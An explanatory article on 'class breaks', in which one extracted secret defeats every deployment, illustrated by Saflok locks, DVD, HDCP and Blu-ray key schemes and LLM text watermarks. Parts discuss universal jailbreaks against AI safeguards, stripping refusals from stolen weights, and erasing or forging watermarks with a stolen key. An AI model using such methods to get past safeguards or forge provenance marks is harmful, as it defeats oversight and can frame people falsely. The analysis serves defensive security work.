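# Class breaks: how one extracted secret can defeat an AI safeguard everywhere it is used

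## What a class break is and how to measure one

A class break is a failure in which one discovery defeats every system that shares the same design or the same secret. The term comes from computer security, where a flaw in one operating system can give an attacker control of every computer that runs it. AI products have the same weakness because a company usually serves one model, behind one set of filters, to many customers. If the company also watermarks the model's output (adds a faint pattern that a detector can recognise), it may well use the same key for every text or image. A method that defeats such a safeguard once will therefore probably work wherever the safeguard is used.

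In *Class Breaks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016) explained the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and a burglar who opens one has to start again at the next door, even if the lock is the same model. But an attacker who finds a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock can make a card that opens every door, and if he publishes his software, people with no skill can open them too. Schneier (1999) had already told an audience of security professionals, in *Security in the Real World*, that only the first attacker needs skill.

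Schneier also draws a comparison from insurance. House fires strike different houses over the course of a year, while a flood reaches the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Insurers can cover both, but they are different kinds of risk, and Schneier thinks computers are shifting the risks of everyday things like cars and locks from the first kind to the second. He also saw that the comparison is limited, because attackers deliberately look for class breaks and reuse them until somebody repairs the flaw.

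A real case very close to his hotel example became public in March 2024. *Unsaflok* (Wouters, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described a way into Saflok locks, a line of electronic hotel locks from the Swiss manufacturer dormakaba. An attacker with one keycard from the hotel, even an expired one, can forge a pair of cards that opens any door in the building. Part of the problem was that the system derived its keys from the card's identification number alone, according to *CVE-2024-29916* (2024), the catalogue entry for the flaw by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE.

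### Three kinds of secret

The secret in a class break is whatever the attacker must obtain for the break to work. For an AI safeguard, it can be a stored key, an input that defeats the safeguard, or the model's weights. These secrets differ most in what the defender can do after an attacker obtains one.

A stored key is a random number that matters only because outsiders do not know it, so the defender can generate a new one instantly. The harder task is getting the new key to everything that used the old one. How hard this is depends on the fleet, meaning all the deployments that rely on the same safeguard. It is easy on a company's own servers but can be very hard for devices in strangers' hands. Schneier warned in 1999 against designs that put one key in every fare machine of a subway or every satellite TV decoder. Such a key is only as safe as the least trusted person with access to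 it. He also had little faith in hiding the key inside the device. A slot machine, for example, is fairly safe on a casino floor, among guards and cameras, but much less so if the casino lets a gambler take it home for a month.

An input that defeats a safeguard differs from a key because nobody chose it and nobody can swap it for another. The usual example is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without any redesign. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why such inputs exist. A model learns from examples where to refuse, and no model generalises perfectly from its training data, so it will fail to refuse some harmful requests. A working input stops working only when the developer changes the model or the filters around it, and even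 then similar inputs may survive. Developers can make the filters stricter, but CNAS notes that they then often block harmless requests from ordinary users as well.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by training the refusals out of it. The developer cannot recall the copy, and releasing a better-protected successor does not affect it, though the stolen model will matter less as stronger ones become common. Stolen weights can also make other breaks easier, because a thief can see the model's internal parameters and tailor attacks to them. Closed models used to be hard to jailbreak, according to CNAS, because attackers could not do this.

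### Six measures

A hotel lock and a language model can be compared on six measures. The table applies them to the Saflok locks, mostly with figures from Wouters and colleagues. The price of the card writer comes from a news report reproduced in Schneier's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024).

| Measure | Meaning | Saflok locks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of the fleet that one extracted secret defeats | One card: every door in one hotel. The method: over 3 million doors in 131 countries |
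| Cost to find | Money, time and skill that the first break takes | About a month's work by a team of specialists |
| Cost to reuse | What each further attack takes once the method is known | One old card from the hotel and a $300 card writer |
| Time to detection | Delay between the first break and the defender's learning of it | Unknown; the locks have been on sale since 1988 |
| Time to repair | Delay between detection and the point where the secret no longer works | 14 months to the first upgraded hotels; 36% of locks after 18 months |
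| What repair cannot undo | Harm that remains after the fix | Any break-ins that have already happened |

Reach has two values here, one for a forged card and one for the method of forging it. Each hotel is a compartment, a part of the fleet with its own secret, so a card from one hotel doesn't work at another. The method does work at other hotels, and requires only an old card from each. The compartments therefore limited what a forged card could open but did very little to limit where the method could be used.

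The repair has been slow because the locks are not on the internet, so a technician has to reprogram them door by door. The hotel also has to reissue its cards and upgrade its front-desk software, and sometimes the lifts and the parking garage need work. Schneier guessed that many of the locks would stay vulnerable permanently.

Time to detection is usually the hardest of the six to establish. Wouters and colleagues knew of no real attack on the locks but could not exclude one, since others may have found the flaw earlier and a lock's records can attribute a forged entry to the wrong card. Time to detection also depends on what the secret does. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *FlipIt* that a thief with a decryption key can listen in without leaving a trace, while using a stolen signing key means producing forged messages, which somebody may notice.

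Outsiders know little about either delay for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that bounty programmes bind researchers to silence, in one case even about flaws the company has already fixed, and that companies grade the severity of the reports themselves. When Barton-Cooper sent Elon Musk's company xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he got only an automated reply. The two also disagree with Google about how long a repair needs to take. Google says these problems require long-term work across disciplines, but they say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They want someone to publish time-to-fix figures for each model, which would help settle this disagreement.

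AI companies have started to grade jailbreaks on their own scales. A draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in July 2026 scores jailbreaks for cyberattacks on four axes: how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a running attack, and how easily attackers can get it. The third axis is close to cost to reuse. The fourth is related to cost to find, although a technique that was hard to discover scores high once it is public. The draft also allows a higher rating where no near-term fix exists, so the rating can also reflect time to repair. CNAS had proposed a similar set of axes in June.

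Neither scale measures reach, which is different from breadth across tasks. A jailbreak that unlocks only one request may still unlock it in every deployment of the model.

The effort needed to find a class break can also change quickly. CNAS reports that in January 2026, testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of testing against Anthropic's defences. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two figures do not show a trend, because they are for different companies' safeguards. But the institute had developed a stronger attack method in between, and any estimate of the effort needed holds only for the methods attackers had at the time.

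### The same average loss, a different risk

Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance of being broken in a given year. If each has its own independent secret, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 deployments. If they all share one secret, there is a 1% chance of losing all 1,000, so the expected loss is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

With independent secrets, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most years have between 4 and 16 losses. The chance of losing all 1,000 in one year is negligible, at 0.01 to the power of 1,000. With a shared secret, the standard deviation is about 99, because the fleet loses all 1,000 in one year out of 100 and none in the other years.

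A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. A fleet with a shared secret has a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of going fifty years without a loss, and its owner could easily conclude that the safeguard was excellent.

Whether the shared design is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of deployments lost. It is worse if losing 1,000 deployments at once does more than a hundred times the harm of losing ten. That seems likely for hotel doors, because a hotel can deal with a burglary but not with every lock in the building being useless on the same night. If a single failure anywhere does as much harm as losing every deployment, the shared design can be better, because at least one of 1,000 independent secrets will almost certainly break.

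Few real fleets have fully independent failures. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) examined networks that run a mixture of programs so that one flaw cannot take down every machine. It found that treating the flaws in different programs as independent overstates how much harder the mixture makes an attacker's work. If the failures of each pair of the 1,000 deployments have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101, and the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 32.

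### What a break is worth to the attacker

So far the 1% has been a fixed number, as it might be for a flood. But an attacker decides whether to try, and the design of the fleet affects that decision.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 deployments, each worth $10 to an attacker, and finding a break costs $5,000. If all the deployments share one secret, the attacker spends $5,000 and collects $100,000. If the fleet is divided into 100 compartments of 100 deployments, each compartment with its own secret, a break still costs $5,000 but yields only 100 × $10 = $1,000, so an attacker motivated by money will leave the fleet alone. With 20 compartments, a break yields $5,000 and the attacker breaks even.

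All of this assumes that breaking one compartment does not make the next one cheaper to break. If the first break costs $5,000 and each of the other 99 costs only $100, the attacker can break all 100 for $14,900 and collect his $100,000. He makes a profit as long as each repeat costs less than about $960. The assumption is badly wrong for the Saflok locks, because the research was the expensive part and does not have to be repeated.

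The cost of a break also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the cryptography. Schneier recalled working out with a colleague that the root key of VeriSign, a company whose certificates vouch for the identity of websites, could be stolen for about $50 million, roughly the price of the company. A key that protects enough other people's property might be worth that to someone. Compartments help by reducing what a thief gains from one key. The defender can also make the theft more expensive. For example, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues suggest in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* splitting one key across several servers so that a thief has to break into all of them.

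### Rotation

Key rotation means replacing a secret on a schedule, or after a leak, so that a stolen copy stops working. Suppose the defender replaces a key every R days and a thief copies it at a random moment, t days after the last replacement. The stolen copy works for another R − t days. Since t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and R, the copy works for R/2 days on average. If the defender rotates the key every 90 days, a stolen copy works for 45 days on average and 90 at most.

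This holds only if the thief cannot repeat the theft. If he can steal each replacement, he will have a working key nearly all the time. Rotation then only makes him spend resources on each new key, though that may still be enough to stop him. In van Dijk and colleagues' model, an attacker and a defender compete for control of a key. Either can take control at any time by spending a fixed amount of resources, and neither learns what the other has done until his own next move. If the defender's moves are frequent enough and use few enough resources, the attacker does best by giving up.

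Bowers and colleagues calculate this for a company with 10,000 keys. One attack costs $10,000 and takes all of them. Each stolen key earns the thief $4 a year, or $40,000 a year in total, so he needs three months of use to cover his costs. If he can tell when the keys change and steals them right afterwards, he can use them for the whole rotation period, so the company has to rotate at least every three months to deter him. If he can't time the theft, he gets half the period on average, and rotating every six months is enough. Replacing a key costs about $1, so rotation costs $4 per key a year in the first case and $2 in the second, far less than the $200 or so a year that a stolen key costs the company.

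Replacing the keys is a bargain mainly because the thief earns so little. A saboteur who values the damage at the full $200 a year per key would recover his $10,000 in under two days. If he can time the theft, the company would have to spend about $200 a year replacing each key to outpace him, which is all the key is worth to it. The example also shows that the number of keys is a poor guide to an attack's reach. This company has 10,000 separate keys, but one attack takes them all, so they form a single compartment against that attack.

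Rotation works much better for keys than for the other secrets. A jailbreak has no expiry date, but a developer who periodically retrains the filters may get a similar effect if the old input fails against the new filters, which someone has to test. Stolen weights have no equivalent, because the copy runs on the thief's own machines without any connection to the developer.

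## How DVD, HDCP and Blu-ray split and revoked their keys

Film studios had trouble rotating keys. A disc player sits in a customer's home, usually without an outside connection, so nobody can send it a new key, and nobody can change a disc after it is sold. The industry therefore gave different players different keys and planned to stop supporting any key that leaked. Attackers broke three systems that relied on this plan: CSS, which protects DVDs; HDCP, which protects the cable between a player and a screen; and AACS, which protects Blu-ray and HD DVD discs.

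### DVD: 409 keys that each opened every disc

The Content Scramble System, or CSS, came to market with the first DVDs in early 1997. According to the August 2000 ruling in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, hundreds of manufacturers held licences, the studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD, and more than five million US households owned a player.

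CSS uses a chain of keys. A title key encrypts the film, and a disk key encrypts the title key. The disc carries 409 copies of the disk key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player uses its own key to decrypt one of these copies, then uses the disk key to decrypt the title key and the title key to decrypt the film. Touretzky (2001), in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, explained that CSS has many player keys so that the studios could stop using a leaked one on future discs without affecting players that have other keys. Touretzky, a computer scientist, was giving evidence for a man whom the DVD licensing body had sued.

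Splitting the keys did not limit how many discs one extracted key could open. Every DVD player had to play every disc, so each of the 409 keys opened all of them. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) called this a global secret.

The first key to leak came from XingDVD, a software player for PCs. Its maker had not protected the key as the licence required, according to The Register's *RealNetworks subsidiary's gaffe led to DVD crack* (1999). In late September 1999, Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms took a licensed player apart and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Reusing the break took very little effort. Hundreds of websites soon offered the program, and the studios' expert needed 20 to 45 minutes to decrypt a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle*.

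The studios revoked the Xing key, so players that relied on it could not play new films. But attackers had other keys by then, and the Norwegian group behind the break said it had found over 170. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed how one player key leads to the rest. An attacker with one player key can compute a disc's disk key, then search for the player key that produced each of the other encrypted copies of that disk key. The CSS cipher is weak enough to make this search quick, whereas a strong cipher would make it infeasible. According to Touretzky, attackers recovered all the player keys in 1999. The studios could hardly revoke all 409, because no existing player could then have played new discs.

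Stevenson also found a way to recover a disc's key without a player key. Each disc carries a check value, which a player uses to confirm that it has the right disk key. A CSS key is 40 bits long, so trying every possible disk key against the check value would take 2^40 attempts, or about a trillion. Flaws in the cipher reduce this to about 2^25 steps, or 34 million, which a 450 MHz PC could do in less than 18 seconds. The cipher's weakness was now a separate class break, which changing the keys could not fix.

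Schneier argued that a better cipher would not have saved the scheme, because a software player has to decrypt the film on a computer that its owner controls, and the owner can copy it from there. Touretzky's account supports this. The first programs for copying DVDs captured frames from the video card while a licensed player was running, without breaking any encryption. Keys can determine which players open a disc, but no key scheme for video can stop the owner of a working player from copying what it shows.

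### HDCP: forty devices reveal the master secret

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) is Intel's system for encrypting video sent from a player to a screen. It also lets each device check that the other is licensed. HDCP splits its keys much more finely than CSS does, giving every device its own public and private key. A player must check a list of revoked devices before it sends anything.

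HDCP lets two devices that have never been connected before agree on a shared key. Its designers wanted this to work on a very cheap chip with fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they used simple sums instead of standard public-key cryptography. A licensing authority holds a master secret, a 40-by-40 table of numbers. Each device's public key is a list of 20 ones and 20 zeros in some order. Its private key is the sum of the table rows at the positions where its public key has a one.

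A two-by-two table with rows (3, 5) and (5, 2) shows how this works. Device A has the public key (1, 0), so its private key is the first row, (3, 5). Device B has the public key (0, 1), so its private key is the second row, (5, 2). To get the shared key, each device adds up its private numbers in the positions where the other device's public key has a 1. For A that is its second number, 5, and for B its first number, also 5. The results always match if the table is symmetric.

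If device C has the public key (1, 1), its private key is the sum of both rows, (8, 7). Anyone who has extracted the private keys of A and B can add them to get C's private key without access to C.

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, published by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues in 2001, showed that the real system fails in the same way. The master table has 1,600 unknown numbers, and each device an attacker opens gives him 40 equations. With 40 suitable devices, he can solve for the whole table in seconds on an ordinary computer. The devices are suitable if none of their public keys is a combination of the others. Forty random devices are suitable about 30% of the time, and 50 random devices include a suitable set of 40 in 99.9% of cases. Devices give out their public keys freely, so the attacker can check this before he opens any of them.

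An attacker might not have to open any devices. A manufacturer could license 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, so Crosby and colleagues concluded that the authority was in effect selling a large part of its master secret to every licensee.

Revocation does not help, because someone with the master table can make new keys that are on no list. They can also build a screen that sends the player's own public key back to it and computes the matching private key on the spot. No blacklist can stop this device, since it has no fixed identity. Possible fixes in Crosby's earlier note on the weakness included revoking every combination of the leaked keys instead of single keys, and issuing at most 39 different public keys. The paper recommended replacing HDCP with standard cryptography, which it estimated would fit in under 30,000 gates.

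The industry kept HDCP. *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, found no sign five years later that the warning had changed Hollywood's plans. In September 2010, somebody posted a 40-by-40 table of numbers online, with instructions for making device keys from it. Intel confirmed within days that the table was HDCP's master key. Much later, in *The master key*, a talk at a hacker congress, segher and Wanda said they had derived it using public sources and some fairly cheap hardware.

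Ed Felten, the centre's director, wrote that the leak "destroys both of the security properties" of HDCP, as Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reported. Anyone could now decrypt the signal on the cable and pass off an unlicensed device as a licensed one. Intel's spokesman did not expect anyone to exploit the key in software alone, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, and said the company would use legal means against unlicensed hardware. In November 2011, The Register (2011) described a circuit board from Ruhr University in Germany, costing little over $200, that sat between a Blu-ray player and a television and decrypted the signal without either device detecting it.

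The leak probably mattered less in practice than this suggests. Felten expected it to have only a minor effect on consumers, because mainstream manufacturers would keep taking licences. He saw HDCP more as a way to control the market than as a security measure, and a leaked key does not cancel a licence agreement.

The HDCP fleet was in effect a single compartment, like the company whose 10,000 keys all fell to one attack. Attackers who opened 39 devices learned little beyond those devices' own keys, but opening a fortieth let them defeat the protection on the whole fleet.

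### Broadcast encryption on a tree of eight players

In the same year as the HDCP warning, three cryptographers presented a way to distribute disc keys that survives any number of leaks. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) gives the full account. It covers broadcast encryption, which means sending everyone the same message in a form that only chosen receivers can read. The receivers are stateless, meaning that they cannot store anything new after they leave the factory, so each disc has to carry all the information about which players the authority has revoked.

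The authority can group eight players as in a knockout tournament, into four pairs, two halves and one group of all eight. Counting each player as a group of one, this makes 15 groups. The authority gives each group its own random key and each player the keys of the groups it belongs to. Player 3, for example, holds four keys: its own, the key of pair 3–4, the key of half 1–4 and the key all eight share.

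To publish a film, the authority picks a new random key and encrypts the film with it. If it has not revoked any players, it encrypts this film key once, with the key of the group of eight, and puts the result in a header on the disc. Every player can then decrypt the film key.

If player 3's four keys leak, the authority must stop using all of them, but it can still reach the other seven players with keys shared by groups that don't include player 3.

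| Level | Groups | Player 3 holds the key of | New discs use the key of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1–8 | 1–8 | none |
| Halves | 1–4, 5–8 | 1–4 | 5–8 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 3–4 | 1–2 |
| Single players | 1 to 8 | 3 | 4 |

The header of a new disc now holds three copies of the film key, encrypted under the key shared by players 5–8, the key shared by players 1–2 and player 4's own key. Player 3 has none of these keys, so it cannot play the disc. If player 6's keys leak as well, the authority uses four copies, for players 1–2, player 4, player 5 and players 7–8. Pooling the keys of players 3 and 6 doesn't help an attacker, because the authority chose each key independently and no sum of known keys gives an unknown one.

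Naor and colleagues call this the complete-subtree method. If the authority has revoked r of N players, each disc needs at most r·log2(N/r) encryptions. Each player stores log2(N) + 1 keys. For N = 8 and r = 1, this gives the three encryptions and four keys in the example.

The other method, subset difference, makes the header much shorter. It has keys for groups of the form "everyone in this branch except those in that smaller branch". After player 3's keys leak, the authority needs only one encryption, using the key for "all eight except player 3". After player 6's keys leak too, it needs two, using the keys for "1–4 except 3" and "5–8 except 6". Revoking r players never takes more than 2r − 1 encryptions.

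Each player now belongs to far too many groups to store a key for each, so players compute their keys from a small number of stored values, called labels. The authority gives the top of a branch a random label. A one-way function then turns each label into three new values: a label for the left half below it, a label for the right half, and the key for "this branch except what lies below this point". A player who has a label can compute the values below it but not those above it.

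For the branch of all eight, player 3 gets the labels of half 5–8, pair 1–2 and player 4. From these it can compute the key for "all except 7" or "all except 1–2", for example, but not the key for "all except 3", which requires a label on its own path. The smaller branches that contain player 3 bring the total to six labels, and the player also gets one key for discs from before any revocation.

The table compares the two methods for about a million players (N = 2^20) and 100 revocations.

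| | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptions per disc, at most | r·log2(N/r) | 2r − 1 |
| For N = 2^20, r = 100 | about 1,336 | 199 |
| Keys or labels per player | log2(N) + 1 | ½·log2(N)² + ½·log2(N) + 1 |
| For N = 2^20 | 21 | 211 |

The players store ten times as much, but the header shrinks to less than a sixth of the size. In simulations with randomly chosen leaks, subset difference needed only about 1.25 encryptions per revoked player, or 125 here. Naor and colleagues also compared subset difference with DVD Audio's scheme at the time, which had 3 MB on each disc for revocation data. Under the same conditions, DVD Audio's scheme could revoke about 10,000 devices and subset difference about 250,000.

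Subset-difference keys are related to each other, as HDCP keys are, but related keys break a scheme only if someone who has several can use the relationship to compute others. An attacker can do this with HDCP keys by addition, but with subset-difference keys would have to run a one-way function backwards. Naor and colleagues prove that the scheme is secure if a group's key looks random even to someone who holds the secrets of every player outside the group, and they show that both methods meet this condition.

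### Finding out whose key leaked

The authority can revoke a player only if it knows which player's keys leaked. Finding this out is called traitor tracing. Naor and colleagues assume that the authority has obtained a pirate decoder, such as a copying program, and can examine it only by feeding it test discs and seeing whether they play.

Suppose the decoder contains player 3's keys. The authority makes a test disc with one copy of the film key for players 1–4 and another for players 5–8, but replaces the first copy with random numbers. The decoder fails, so it must depend on a key from players 1–4. The authority then splits those four into two pairs and repeats the test, and after one more split only player 3 is left. With a million players, this takes about 20 splits.

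A decoder with keys from several players is harder to trace, because it may still work when the authority spoils one copy. The authority therefore replaces the copies with random data one by one, leaving the earlier ones spoiled. A decoder that plays the intact disc will fail once every copy is random, so its success rate must drop noticeably at some step. The copy spoiled at that step belongs to a group that contains a leaking player, so the authority splits that group and starts again.

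The search ends when the authority has isolated a leaking player or found a way to encrypt discs so that honest players can read them but the decoder can't. Either result is enough to protect new discs. The method works for any number of leaking players, but it assumes that the tester can reset the decoder after each test. Otherwise, a decoder that detected the testing could stop responding. The tester can always reset a software decoder.

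Tracing of this kind finds leaked keys, but it does not help when somebody shares a copy of the decrypted film. For that case, Naor and colleagues point to watermarks, where different players receive slightly different versions of some scenes, so that a pirated copy can be traced to the player it came from.

### Blu-ray and the limits of revocation

AACS, the system for Blu-ray and HD DVD, had all of these tools. It uses subset difference, which *Complete tree subset difference broadcast encryption scheme and its analysis* (Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, 2012) calls the most popular broadcast encryption scheme. Each player has a few hundred device keys, which correspond to the labels above, and can use them to compute billions of processing keys, which correspond to the group keys. A processing key unlocks the title key, which unlocks the film.

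The first attackers extracted title keys from software players, one film at a time. In February 2007, someone using the name Arnezami extracted a processing key from an HD DVD player program, and it opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) explained that all existing discs used the same 512 processing keys. Each player could compute exactly one of them, and any one was enough to open a disc.

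A reader's comment under the post suggested where the number came from. The AACS tree has 31 levels, but players hold labels only for branches of up to 22 levels, so the tree splits into 2^9 = 512 separate branches and every disc needs at least one encryption for each. Naor and colleagues had described the trade-off in splitting a tree this way. The header gets longer, but by their formula a player stores roughly half as much, about 250 labels and keys instead of 497.

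Because no players had been revoked, every AACS disc used the keys of the largest groups, like the discs in the example before player 3 leaked. One of those keys was therefore enough to open every disc. The authorities could have varied the groups from disc to disc, according to Princeton CITP. In the small tree, they might encrypt one film for the two halves and the next for the four pairs. A key taken from the first disc would then not open the second, and an attacker who published several keys would reveal more about which player he had. As it was, Arnezami's key narrowed the search to about 0.2% of players, or one in 512. AACS also had a tracing feature called sequence keys, but the Princeton researchers had not seen any discs that used it.

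Tracing would have added little here, because the title keys were already known to have come from WinDVD, a popular program for playing discs on PCs. The harder problem was revoking WinDVD's keys. A spokesman for the AACS licensing body told reporters, in a statement reproduced by CDRinfo, that each hardware player has its own set of keys, which the authority can revoke without affecting any other player. But blacklisting WinDVD's keys would have cut off its honest users too. The Princeton researchers, writing on their blog Freedom to Tinker, therefore expected the authority to send out an update with new keys before blacklisting the old ones.

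In April 2007, about two months after the leak, the licensing body announced a fix, and makers of PC players offered patches with new keys, Fox News reported. New discs could then carry a new header. A player with revoked keys computes a wrong key from that header and cannot play the disc, according to AACS documentation quoted in BetaNews' *HD DVD User Claims to Have Bypassed AACS Encryption*. But instructions for getting round the updated WinDVD appeared on a hacker forum almost immediately, and another workaround using an Xbox 360 HD DVD drive soon followed. New keys did not help for long while attackers could extract them from the same kind of program.

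Freedom to Tinker pointed out that an attacker can also delay revocation by publishing title keys without revealing which player they came from. The authority then does not know what to revoke, and the attacker can keep decrypting new films. Arnezami gave up this advantage by publishing a more powerful key, which the authority could stop using on later discs.

None of this affected the discs people already owned, because their headers could not be changed and still contained a copy of the film's key that Arnezami's processing key could open. Schneier (2007) noted in *More AACS Cracking* that the designers of both formats had expected such breaks and had built in ways to recover security for future films.

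Films released before a key is revoked remain exposed, and they can be a large share of the total. Suppose DVDs had used a perfect revocation scheme, and the studios had revoked a leaked key in August 2000, with 4,000 films already out and 40 new ones coming each month. It would have taken 100 months, more than eight years, for protected films to match the number of unprotected ones. Reissuing the old films with new keys would not have helped much, because an attacker needs only one old disc to make an unprotected copy.

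## Text watermark keys

A watermark key lets a company recognise text that its own language model wrote. The company uses the key to mark text as the model writes it, and later to check a text for the mark. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all mark their models' text this way. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI providers to make generated text detectable by machine. Anyone who has the key can also forge the mark, so the company can't give the key to everyone who might want to check a text.

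### How the key marks a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a probability, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a secret key to bias this draw. A pseudorandom function turns the key and the preceding token (or the last few tokens) into a number. This number splits the vocabulary into a green list, which might contain a quarter of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The model adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before drawing. The next token has a different predecessor, so it gets a different green list.

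The bonus has much effect only where more than one token is likely. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% probability and only "grey" is green, the bonus raises the probability of "grey" to 88%. But if "Obama" has a 99.9% probability after "Barack" and is red, its probability falls only to about 99.3%. Code, formulas and quotations therefore carry a much weaker mark than an essay does.

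To check a text, the detector uses the key to work out the green list at each position and counts the green words. It doesn't need the model. Suppose the green list is a quarter of the vocabulary and a text of 200 words contains 110 green ones. Chance predicts 200 × 0.25 = 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.12. The score is

z = (110 − 50) / 6.12 = 9.8

so the count is 9.8 standard deviations above what chance predicts. For a text written without the key, the probability of this is less than one in a billion billion. A detector that flags everything above z = 4 should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. With that threshold, a green list of a quarter and a bonus of 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 99.4% of passages of about 200 tokens from a small open model.

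### Google's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text changes how a model draws each token from its probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes the method as a tournament between candidate tokens. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, sometimes the same token more than once. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in each round. In each match, the candidate with the higher score advances, and a coin toss settles ties.

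Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "wet". In the first round, "grey" and "wet" score 1 and "overcast" scores 0. "Grey" beats "overcast", and the other "grey" ties with "wet" and loses the coin toss. In the second round, "grey" scores 0 and "wet" scores 1, so the model writes "wet". The detector recomputes these scores for the words in a text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 in unmarked text and is higher in marked text. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. They also give a more efficient calculation, because running the full tournament would take over a billion candidates for every word.

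Averaged over all possible scores, each word is exactly as likely to be chosen as it would be without the watermark, because the scores raise its chances as often as they lower them. Google compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's mark as a version of the same method. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces it to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, in October 2026. The Chinese newspaper report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) explains it with the example of a model that is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys might raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across all keys is still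 50%, but anyone who holds the actual key knows which word it favors.

For text watermarks, a provider's fleet is everything its models write. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it marks text "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". According to InfoQ (2026), that includes the website, the developer interface, the coding tool Claude Code and partners' cloud services. Anthropic says it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. It mentions only one key in its explanation, and if there is only one, losing it would affect every marked text Claude has written.

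### What a thief can do with the key

Someone who steals the key can erase the watermark by changing fewer words. In the example with 110 green words, the score stays above 4 until the count falls to 74, so an attacker has to remove 36 green words. If each green list depends on the word before, changing a word also changes the list for the next one. An attacker with the key can look for changes that turn two green words red at once, and may need as few as 18. Without the key, the attacker is changing words blindly. Each change lowers the chance of a green word from 55% to 25% at both that position and the next, which removes about 0.6 green words on average, so the attacker needs about 60 well-spaced changes.

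But an attacker hardly needs the key for this, since a paraphrasing program can make 60 changes in seconds. 樊 reports that in OpenAI's tests, the detector caught 92% of unaltered 400-token passages, 66% after testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after they replaced 25%. The mark is also harder to detect in short texts. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector finds it in about 80% of 200-token passages when OpenAI aims for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

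The more serious use of a stolen key is spoofing, or putting the mark on text that the company's model never wrote. The thief can have any other model apply the company's rule as it writes, or he can edit something a person wrote. A 200-word passage by a human has about 50 green words and needs 75 to reach z = 4. The thief can reach that number by swapping at most 25 or so red words for green synonyms, and then accuse the writer of using AI.

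Carmona and colleagues consider forgery more damaging than erasing the mark, because it produces false evidence against a company or a person. Forgery also puts every positive result in doubt, while erasure affects one text at a time. Negative results were already weak evidence, because the text might be short, edited or from another company's model, and Anthropic itself says its key can't confirm that a human wrote something. Positive results were worth trusting because false alarms are so rare, but the false-alarm rate applies only to writers who don't know the rule. Once a stranger has the key, any positive result might be a forgery, so even correct results are open to doubt, and a company could blame a forger for something its model really did write.

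Some spoofing needs no key. An attacker can reverse the meaning of a genuine answer by inserting the word "not". Nearly all the green words are still there, so the detector still finds the mark. A positive result can therefore show that the model was probably involved, but not that the text is unaltered.

### Which designs resist imitation

Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) report in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* that researchers have also approximated the rules of some watermarks from a model's outputs alone, in one case for under $50. These watermarks can fail even when the key stays secure on the company's server.

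How well a design resists this depends largely on how many green lists it uses. The simplest scheme has one fixed list for all text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a scheme that looks at one preceding token has 50,000 lists, and one that combines four preceding tokens has 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸. Nobody will see enough text to learn more than a tiny fraction of them.

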